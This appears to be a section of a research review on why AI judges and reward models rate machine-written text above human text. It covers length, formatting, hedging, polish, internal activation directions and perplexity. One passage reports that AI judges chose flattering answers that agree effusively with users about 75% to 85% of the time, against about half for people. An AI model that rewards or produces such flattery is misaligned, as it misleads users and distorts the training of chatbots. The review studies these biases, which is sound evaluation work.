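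The best recent evidence on readers comes from *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen keen readers compared professional and machine translations of 15 new French, Polish and Japanese novels, with two readers for each book. They first read an excerpt of about 8,000 words from the start of each version. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. They preferred the professional translation of the whole excerpt in 19 of 30 cases, which was not statistically significant. When comparing passages, they preferred the professional translation in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant result.

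The readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, but this can hardly explain the result. They identified the machine version correctly in only 17 of 30 cases, so this preference would have favoured the machine version almost as often as the professional one. Yet every automatic metric in the study, including the language models acting as judges, favoured the machine translations.

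Part of that disagreement comes from how Ferstler and colleagues produced the machine translations. GPT-5.4 translated each passage, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed it for accuracy, voice and style. Passages with serious faults went through up to three rounds of revision. The accuracy review used a modified version of LiTransProQA, a question-based test of literary translation that was also one of the metrics in the final comparison. The machine text had therefore passed an AI review before any judge scored it, but the professional text had not gone through one. A GPT or Claude judge would also be related to the translator, so self-preference is possible.

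Round-trip translation offers a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the content nearly the same. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) sets a human text against a version that a machine has translated into another language and back. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the measure of bias is

$$S = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks the machine version in both orders}}{\text{pairs where the judge picks the same version in both orders}}$$

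A judge with no preference scores 50%. A round trip seldom improves a text, so quality is unlikely to explain a much higher score. However, the measure counts only the pairs in which the judge was consistent, so the score can look dramatic when there are few such pairs.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Human text | Judges | Readers favoured | Judges favoured |
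|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Iter and colleagues | Freelancers' news summaries | GPT-4 | Little agreement | Machine |
| *Blind to the Human Touch* | Reference summaries of about 100 words | Nine mostly small models | Not tested | Machine |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Reference summaries, often of long sources | Five leading models of 2026 | Human | Human |
| Tutone and colleagues | Stories from Reddit | Llama 3.3 70B | Nearly equal | Machine |
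| Ferstler and colleagues | Published literary translations | Metrics, including AI judges | Human | Machine |

The quality of the human text probably accounts for some of this. A judge that adds a small bonus to machine writing will still put the human text first if it is much better. Source length also matters, because a long source gives a careful writer more chances to pick out what is important. In the popular-science set, the judges scored the human summaries higher for informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest third. Short news summaries leave less room for such a lead. But good human writing doesn't guarantee a higher score from an automatic judge. Readers preferred the professional translations two times in three, yet the metrics scored the machine translations higher.

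The rubric is another plausible cause. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had judges score informativeness and faithfulness, which can be checked against the source, and human-written text led mainly on those two criteria. On coherence and conciseness, which depend more on the prose, the judges put some models slightly ahead. *Blind to the Human Touch* asked only which summary was best. Stories give a judge little to score except the prose.

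Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues similarly argue that earlier studies found people also preferred machine summaries because raters who give a single overall preference can judge fluency instead of content. However, their own win rates come from an overall ranking, and the human summaries still won. Perhaps raters who have just scored faithfulness give it more weight when they rank. A detailed rubric does not always help either, since the judge of the stories had a separate definition for each of eleven qualities and favoured the machine on all of them.

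The difference may come from the judges themselves. The only study in the table where they favoured human text used the strongest models of spring 2026, while GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and the small models are older or weaker. Stronger judges may be better at noticing that a fluent summary has left something out. The machine summaries in that study also came from the strongest models, so it is less likely that the human summaries won only because the machine ones were poor. But the judges, the rubric and the human texts all differed from those in the other studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A direct test would have the 2026 judges score the freelancers' news summaries from 2023, and have Llama 3.3 70B score the six summaries that the newer judges ranked.

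## Is the machine text simply better?

A judge that prefers the machine text may be right. Models rarely misspell a word or lose track of a sentence, so a rater who rewards clean, well-organised prose will often prefer their writing. On this view, the preference reflects better writing and isn't a bias. The opposing view is that human readers don't share the preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this as its working definition of bias, provided the preference is systematic. On a third view, neither judges nor human readers set a single standard. A novelist and a casual reader may want different things from a story, so a judge could be right for one and wrong for the other.

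Researchers have tried to settle the matter with blind readers, questions that have checkable answers, rewritten texts, and a "gold" score from a consensus of judges. (Studies of conference reviews instead use regressions to adjust for quality.)

### Blind readers

If machine text is better in ways that people can notice, blind readers should choose it about as often as judges do. *Judging the Judges* applied this test to pairs in which one side used markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people read 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown side 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. GPT-4o's rate was close to the readers', so its preference may reflect a real gain in readability. With only 60 human verdicts, the readers' true rate could lie between about 45% and 70%, so the 17-point gap is doubtful.

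A gap of this kind shows that the judge isn't responding only to merits that these readers also see and value. The judge may still have noticed something they missed, which was also the difficulty with the small panel that Laurito and colleagues used. Judge and readers can also be compared on texts of the same origin. Tutone and colleagues compared how their AI judge and their readers ranked the 100 human stories, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely and were unrelated to its surprise scores, while readers connected creativity with novelty, originality and surprise.

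A judge that was good at recognizing what readers value should have done better than this. But each story had only a few human ratings, which adds noise, and the judge's creativity scores were too close to the maximum to rank the stories well.

### Questions with checkable answers

Answers to maths and programming problems can be checked against an answer key instead of being judged by readers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks. They measured accuracy on the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own maths solution, that solution was correct 97% of the time, so most of its apparent favouritism was justified. But when its own solution was wrong and the other model's was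 right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 problems correctly and, as the judge, picks its own answer on all 96 and on three of the four it got wrong. When it picks its own answer, it is right 97% of the time (96 of 99), even though it picks three quarters of its own wrong answers.

Even those errors need not come from favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

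$$\Delta s = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ picks the first of two answers to question $x$, $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer, $o_K$ is another model's wrong answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that both compete against. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong maths answers a 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers 34%, so 20 points remained (on only 20 problems). Llama 3.1 8B gave its own 33% and the others' 38%. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control.

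An answer key rules out the explanation that the judge chose the better answer, and the control rules out plain incompetence. But neither study included answers written by people, so neither tests whether judges prefer machine text. Researchers could test this by collecting wrong answers from people and from models, and seeing whether judges are fooled by the models' answers more often. The result would still apply mainly to tasks where prose matters little, because essays and stories have no answer key, and two correct explanations can differ in how well they explain.

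### Rewriting a text and keeping its content

Another approach is to have a model paraphrase a human text, so that the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant passages and then uses them to answer a question. The researchers took 1,000 questions with human-written passages from each of two collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrased every passage, and the researchers checked that the paraphrases kept the correct answer. The same two models then scored the passages for quality from 1 to 5.

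| Collection and judge | Human passages | GPT-3.5's versions | Llama 2's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 3.94 |
| MS MARCO, GPT-3.5 | 3.93 | 4.06 | 4.13 |
| MS MARCO, Llama 2 | 3.54 | 3.86 | 3.91 |

Each judge scored both machine versions above the human one, and GPT-3.5 scored Llama's versions above its own. These scores show a preference for machine text across model families, though Chen, Jin and colleagues discuss the result as self-preference.

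They then asked the judges to score how suitable each passage was for answering the question. GPT-3.5's preference almost vanished, with gaps of 0.09 points or less. Llama's gaps narrowed to 0.16–0.23 on MS MARCO but grew to 0.44–0.56 on Natural Questions. Telling the judges to focus on substance therefore reduced the preference in GPT-3.5, but not reliably in Llama.

The preference mostly disappeared when the models had to answer questions using the passages. Each model received two passages, one written by a person and one by the model itself. When the passages gave different answers, the model's reply showed which one it had relied on. If authorship had mattered, the model should have relied on the true passage more often when it had written that passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 relied on the true passage 70.9% of the time when it had written it and 70.3% when a person had. For Llama,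 the figures were 81.0% and 81.4%. The differences on MS MARCO were also under one point.

When both passages contained the same correct answer, the models reported using each about equally often. But when both were false, GPT-3.5 favoured its own passage over the human one 64% of the time on Natural Questions. It also chose passages it had written from scratch to fit the question 86% of the time on one collection and 75% on the other, though in that test the passages differed in content. Position bias could also hide a modest preference, since GPT-3.5 relied on the first passage in about two thirds of its comparisons with human text.

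So a judge can overrate machine-written text when asked to score it and still treat it fairly when looking for a fact. The experiment used models from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

Because the machine passages were rewrites of the human ones, better facts can't explain their higher scores, but clearer writing might. Every human passage from Natural Questions was exactly 100 words long, which suggests that it was cut from a longer article, perhaps in mid-sentence. A model would naturally tidy up such a fragment. The MS MARCO passages varied in length, though, and the preference for rewrites was at least as large there. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, most of all for clarity and excitement. A judge that scores a paraphrase higher may therefore agree with human readers,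 but Chen, Jin and colleagues didn't have people rate the passages.

Their most troubling result is that both models, when asked about quality, scored their own passages with false answers 0.06 to 0.31 points above human passages with true ones. This may be less troubling than it seems, because the question was about quality in general and the models often had no way to spot the error. Without a passage to consult, they failed 37% to 56% of the questions on all five attempts.

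### A consensus gold score

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* builds a substitute from other judges. Let $\delta$ be how much better a model's answer is than its rival's. A fair judge picks the model's answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. If a judge adds a bonus $b$ to its own answers, it picks them with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all questions:

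$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

The gold verdict is the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the judges under test come from other model families. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B's answers had a win rate of 54.5% under the gold verdict. Qwen itself gave them 52.3%, which suggests that it slightly underrated its own answers. Its rival, Llama 3.1 70B, gave them 50.0%, so a comparison of the two judges without the gold verdict would have looked like self-preference by Qwen.

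The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model's win rate was 63% under the human verdicts and 66% under the gold verdicts, and the two sets of verdicts matched on 74 of the 100 pairs. Chance would produce about 54 matches, so the gold verdicts reflect human preferences to some extent but still often differ from them.

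The assumption is reasonable for self-preference, because a model wrote both answers and the gold judges have no reason to favour either. It fails when one of the texts is human, because a bonus that every judge gives to machine text cancels out, as it does in the formula for own-family preference. Suppose two texts are equally good and all the judges share a bonus of 1 for machine text. The gold judges and the tested judge each pick the machine text 73% of the time, so the tested judge's DBG score is zero, although it favours the machine text by 23 points. A fair judge would pick the machine text 50% of the time, score −23 and appear to be biased towards human text.

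Roytburg and colleagues warn that gold labels from models may contain biases unrelated to self-preference. The formula can also be applied to machine text if blind human readers supply the gold verdict, but it then measures only the gap between the judge's verdicts and theirs.

One experiment in *Beyond the Surface* would be easier to adapt to comparisons of human and machine text. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference, measured by its DBG score, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style therefore accounted for much of the preference, but not all of it. If a model rewrote a human text and a machine text in the same way, both would be in machine prose, and any remaining preference would probably be about their content.

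### Human readers as a yardstick

Readers can sometimes tell whether a machine wrote a text even when the author's name is hidden. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 native speakers to tell human text from machine text in 16 datasets covering nine languages. They were right 87.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy was close to chance on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, and at least 97% on Chinese essays and online answers. All 19 worked or studied in language technology and were familiar with model output, so ordinary readers would probably do worse.

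Ten of these annotators also said which texts they preferred in six datasets. They could choose the human text, a machine text from an ordinary prompt, a machine text from a prompt designed to make it more human-like, or none. They chose the human text in about half of cases. Wang and colleagues describe this as an even split, but a reader choosing at random among the three texts would pick the human one only a third of the time.

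Annotators who could reliably identify the human text generally favoured it. On the datasets where detection was harder, annotators chose a machine text at least two thirds of the time, which is not clearly more than random choice would give. Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour fellow humans when they recognise them. Annotators may also have liked the human texts for the same names, dates and concrete details that made them identifiable. The datasets differed in language and genre, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

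Beliefs about authorship can also make people favour text that AI helped write. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27–28% each for those written entirely by humans and entirely by a model. The preference came mainly from the group who knew how each abstract had been written, 55% of whom chose the model-edited version.

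Readers' training also affects which text they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models were guided only by prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers favoured the machine text for quality, picking it in 50% to 62% of trials depending on the model. They also barely agreed with one another. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. An AI judge that mildly favoured the machine excerpts would therefore look accurate if its choices were compared with the general readers', but biased if they were compared with the trained readers'.

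*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers a way to describe such disagreements by modeling each reader's opinion as a weighted sum of features of the text, with different weights for different readers. In this model, an AI judge is another reader with its own weights. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) makes a similar point about school essays, calling human ratings "not an unqualified ground truth" because they depend on who reads the essays and what instructions they are given.

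Some judges' tastes are still better than others'. A judge usually stands in for particular people, such as shoppers or teachers, and its preference is an error if those people don't share it. But many studies use whichever readers were available. The readers in the multilingual study, for example, were language-technology researchers, whose taste in Arabic tweets or Chinese essays may differ from that of the people who normally read them.

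## Which features of machine prose do judges reward?

Judges can favour machine text without identifying its author, so they must be responding to something in the writing. The main candidates are length, formatting, polish and a lack of hedging words such as "perhaps". A feature can explain an unjustified preference only if machine text has more of it than human text, judges reward it when the content stays the same, and human readers value it less than judges do.

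### One answer, feature by feature

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The table starts with a person's short answer and changes one feature at a time, with the new words in italics.

| Change | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | I think the starch crystallises faster at fridge temperature. Keep bread on the counter, or freeze it. | 17 |
| Hedge removed | The starch crystallises faster at fridge temperature. Keep bread on the counter, or freeze it. | 15 |
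| Wording polished | Starch *undergoes accelerated crystallisation* at *refrigerator temperatures*. *Store* bread *at room temperature*, or freeze it. | 15 |
| Padding added | *Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because* starch undergoes accelerated crystallisation at refrigerator temperatures. *As a result, the bread becomes stale sooner than it otherwise would. To keep your bread from going stale so quickly, it is best to* store *it* at room temperature, or *alternatively* freeze it. | 49 |

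Formatting then makes the padded version look like a chatbot's reply:

Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because starch crystallises faster at refrigerator temperatures. It's best to store bread at room temperature or freeze it.

The last version is three times as long as the first but gives the same reason and the same two suggestions. It leaves out only the writer's doubt. If a judge preferred it to the first, nobody could tell which change was responsible, so the better experiments change one feature at a time.

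### Length

The early evidence came from comparisons that didn't control for content. In *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, a 2023 study by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained people answered 327 prompts. Their answers averaged 69 tokens (words or pieces of words), and half had 42 or fewer. GPT-4 ranked these answers below those of three of the four chatbots in the test. One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, and the person wrote "Fiction". A chatbot called Koala wrote a paragraph that described the novel's heroine as one of two men in love with the same woman. GPT-4 gave the paragraph the best possible rating and called it more detailed and accurate.

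Hugging Face concluded that GPT-4 was heavily biased against concise, correct answers, though some of the preference may have been fair because a one-word answer often leaves out something useful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews later work that found GPT-4 favoured longer answers even when quality was comparable, and sometimes when the longer answer was wrong. According to one analysis in that review, most of the advantage comes from the extra information in longer answers.

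People also tend to prefer the longer of two ordinary chatbot answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in several collections. In votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, winners averaged 192 words, 20% more than the losers' 160. In GPT-4's verdicts for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, winners averaged 325 words, 36% more than the losers' 239. The two sets contained different questions and answers, so these figures suggest, but don't prove, that GPT-4 favors length more than people do.

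In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) controlled the content more tightly. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both texts in each pair, any general tidying affected both. They tested three AI judges and four reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then used to train chatbots. The models picked the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Length was one of the two features on which the AI judges differed most from people.

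Results from 2026 vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer, minus the share in which it picked the shorter one.

| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
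| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama's lean amounts to 22 pairs out of 50, and Claude's to only six, which is weak evidence that Claude penalises padding. The paper's main claims include a preference for concise answers in all five judges, but these figures contradict that. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful, but not when it was filler.

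The evidence of a penalty for verbosity is firmer among reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, with some solutions rewritten to be at least two or three times as long. The four newer models picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 75% to 85% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% to 71% of the time when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, did better when the correct solution was verbose (84%) than when it was concise (50%). These results may not carry over to essays, because extra explanation in maths gives a reader more to check and may look like confusion.

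*Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in any of its 21 judges (the largest value was 0.010), but it used only one benchmark and one set of instructions, and warns against generalising. But *AudioJudge* (2025), which studied models that assess recorded speech, found that every judge preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal.

Length can explain part of the preference when chatbot answers compete with short human ones and the judge favors padding. It can't explain much of the preference for GPT-4's abstracts, which Laurito and colleagues matched in length to the human ones, or for the machine summaries in *Blind to the Human Touch*, which were about 100 words long, like the human summaries.

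### Headings, lists and bold type

Most judges favor formatting more strongly than length. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers for each feature by removing it from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the version with bold type had a win rate of 89.5%, and the version with a list had 75.75%. Versions with emojis or web links also had win rates above 86%. Some reward models had quite different preferences. ArmoRM gave bold type a win rate of 98% but was neutral about lists, and Zephyr preferred answers without bold.

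Chatbots use a lot of the formatting that these judges reward. All the leading AlpacaEval models that Zhang and colleagues examined used bold type and lists heavily. None of these experiments counted formatting in human answers, but people rarely put headings and bold type in a short reply, so machine text very probably has more of both.

Human readers also like formatting, though it is unclear how much. In Chatbot Arena, people favoured answers with bold type and lists, but less strongly than GPT-4 did. Unlike GPT-4, they didn't favour emojis and links. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. People and models matched even more closely in the controlled pairs, where the models picked the list version 89.5% of the time and the reward models'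 rate was about the same as the human raters'.

In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, four of the five judges picked markdown text far more often than people did. Part of this conflict may arise because Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters, which exaggerates a moderate preference. Their raters were also paid online workers who had passed a test for AI-related tasks, while the markdown comparison relied on two people. The safest reading is that judges exaggerate a preference that people also have.

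A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one after removing lists from the comparisons, and it picked versions with lists 51% of the time. Adding examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%.

Formatting matters mostly for chatbot answers and advice. Stories and abstracts are normally continuous prose, so formatting probably doesn't explain why judges prefer machine stories.

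### Hedging

Judges usually give text a lower score when experimenters add expressions of uncertainty to it, contrary to the common assumption that judges reward the cautious, balanced tone of chatbots.

The most thorough test is *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It took 2,000 factual answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, and used GPT-4o to add either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", or a marker of confidence, such as "very confidently". People checked that the additions read naturally. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

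| Judge | Unmarked | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Some of the hedges were strong. One answer began with a statement that it could not be definitive, which a judge might take as a failure to answer. Yet human raters' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on unmarked answers to 87.0% on hedged ones. About 85% of the answers were correct, so regularly rejecting hedged answers would have lowered the raters' accuracy. By the same measure, GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from 91% to 76%. The human test covered 100 answers, with three raters for each version, so it rules out a penalty as large as GPT-4o's but not a small one.

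GPT-4 Turbo was less tolerant of hedging in pairwise comparisons. It picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 92.9% of the time when neither had a hedge, and 86.3% when only the correct one did. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Hedging could also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers alone.

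Judges also penalise milder hedges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score hedged and confident versions of job interview answers, and all seven scored the hedged versions lower on average. The gap ranged from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave hedged answers 2.44 and confident ones 3.74. The versions sometimes also differed in content. One confident answer explained how the candidate used algorithms, while the hedged version mentioned only efficient solutions. In another pair, the hedge made the answer more accurate, because it said that Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows, is "mainly" concerned with the worst case. The confident version left out "mainly", although the notation applies to other cases too.

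Tone affects people too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged explanations lowered readers' trust and confident ones raised it, even when the answer was wrong. Having a reference answer to check against probably protected the raters in the factual test. An interviewer has no such reference and might well penalize "I think" to some extent, as the judges do.

This penalty favours machine text if it hedges less than human text. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models hedged little because they prioritised helpfulness and decisiveness. In another study it describes, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Neither finding compares models with people answering the same questions, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

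Vagueness is a better candidate than hedging for a machine habit that judges overrate, and people who assume that judges like caution may be confusing the two. A hedge admits doubt about a particular claim, while a vague answer makes broad claims that are hard to fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, both AI judges and reward models chose vague answers more often than people did. In the paper's example about exercise, the vague answer lists weight, body composition, health and well-being, while the specific one explains that exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Most of the questions were about language technology, where readers want detail. Human text may also be more specific, since annotators in the multilingual study by Wang and colleagues recognised it partly by its names, dates and concrete details.

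### Polish and tone

Polish covers grammar, vocabulary and manner, and judges don't respond to all three in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors sometimes scored higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Models make few grammatical mistakes, so a judge that weighs grammar too heavily will favour their text over a person's rougher but more accurate answer.

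Reward models favor technical vocabulary far more than people do. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and weight becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". When only one of two answers in the training data used such terms, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' preference for it in the controlled pairs was much stronger.

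Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because a model and raters who each chose at random would disagree half the time. The better evidence is how often the models and the raters each pick the exaggerated version.

The three AI judges chose flattering answers, which agreed effusively with the user, about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Every question expressed an opinion that an answer could agree with, such as the view that modern art is lazy. This preference would help chatbots in conversation but can hardly affect how judges rate a product listing or a summary.

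Whether judges reward a confident tone appears to depend on what they have to decide. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with an affirmative tone in nearly 89% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but when it had to pick the correct answer, adding a marker of confidence to that answer lowered its success rate from 92.9% to 89.8%. Most of the other judges in that test also preferred a plain statement to an emphatic one. Confident writers may therefore have an advantage over hesitant ones mainly because they leave out phrases like "I'm not sure", and adding words like "certainly" may help little.

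### Inside the judge

All of these experiments change the text and measure how the score changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, also examined what happens inside the model. They altered each of 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks with seven kinds of cue, in a version meant to raise the score and a version meant to lower it. Some cues changed the wording, and others only added a note, for example that most reviewers had liked the answer.

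A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of the judge's input, once for the original answer and once for the altered one. The difference between the two gives the direction in which the cue moved the judge's internal state. They kept the pairs in which the cue had also changed the score substantially, using a threshold of two points out of ten. From these they estimated a typical direction for each kind of cue, for instance by taking a median of the differences or by finding the boundary that best separated original answers from altered ones.

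A direction found in this way could be a mere by-product of the cue, so they tested whether moving along it changed the score. They added it to the activation at one layer and let the model finish as usual:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. Moving an unaltered answer's activation along the direction reproduced the biased score, and moving an altered answer's activation backwards brought its score close to the original. A random direction of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect. The directions also helped predict when Llama 3.1 8B would mark down an altered answer on three benchmarks not used to find them. The prediction scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

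These causal tests covered three cues that lower scores. They show that a judge's bias can take a specific form inside the model, but not that padding or polished wording raises scores in the same way.

The effect of each cue appears separately only for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average for the original answers was 5.84 out of 10:

| Change to the answer | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 6.00 | +0.16 |
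| Shortening | 5.24 | −0.60 |
| Scholarly wording | 6.01 | +0.17 |
| Emotional wording | 5.77 | −0.07 |
| Note claiming professional revision | 6.61 | +0.77 |
| Note admitting raw, unreviewed AI output | 5.27 | −0.57 |

Each average covers 4,500 answers, so the gains from padding and scholarly wording are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Merely claiming that someone had polished the answer raised its score more than four times as much as scholarly wording did.

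Shortening answers hurt them nearly four times as much as padding helped. The paper's example of shortening cuts a 28-word answer to 19 words and keeps the reasoning and the conclusion. Graduate students compared 250 pairs of original and length-edited answers and rated the edited ones 2.94 on average for overall quality, where 3 means equal to the original. Much of this judge's apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a penalty for short ones, which would most hurt terse human answers like those in Hugging Face's test.

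A separate table covers all seven judges but pools the different cues, so it doesn't show the effect of length or wording alone. For GPT-4.1, the average increase in score was 0.02 and the average decrease was 0.36. The decrease includes reactions to notes that called the author an extremist or claimed that reviewers disliked the answer, and the increase leaves out two supposedly flattering cues that had lowered scores. The table does suggest that stronger judges are less sensitive to such cues overall, since the averages for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.24 and 0.85.

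Models wrote all the original answers in this study, as in most experiments that change one feature at a time. The results show how judges react when machine prose becomes longer, plainer or less certain. To measure how much each feature contributes to the preference for machine text over human text, researchers would have to add the features one by one to human answers.

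## Why would a judge favour text from a different model?

If a judge favours text from another developer's model, the cause must be something the two models share. Length and formatting explain part of the preference in chatbot answers, but not in abstracts of matched length. Judges may also favour wording they find predictable, share the writing model's preferences because of similar training, or recognise machine writing and rate it higher. Most of the relevant experiments were designed to explain self-preference and compared only machine texts, so they provide little direct evidence about human text.

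### Predictable wording

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. It can also read a finished text and work out how probable each word was. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number, which is high when the text surprises the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a text begins "The bread" and a model reads two possible continuations. The probabilities here are invented.

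| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| went stale overnight | 0.5, 0.64, 0.2 | 0.064 | 2.5 |
| went leathery overnight | 0.5, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.001 | 10 |

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing each word from ten equally likely options. One unusual word quadrupled the perplexity, although the second version is good English and arguably more vivid.

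*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether judges favour text with low perplexity, using pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already compared. GPT-4 showed strong self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they looked for the cause in six small open models. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested later. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written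 one of the answers. They concluded that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, and that a model's own text is the most familiar to it.

This would also explain a preference for other models' text. Models write by choosing likely words, and models trained on similar material should often agree about which words are likely. People are freer to choose unlikely words. Human text would then have a higher perplexity for every judge, whichever model wrote the competing text. But Wataoka and colleagues compared only machine answers, so they did not test this.

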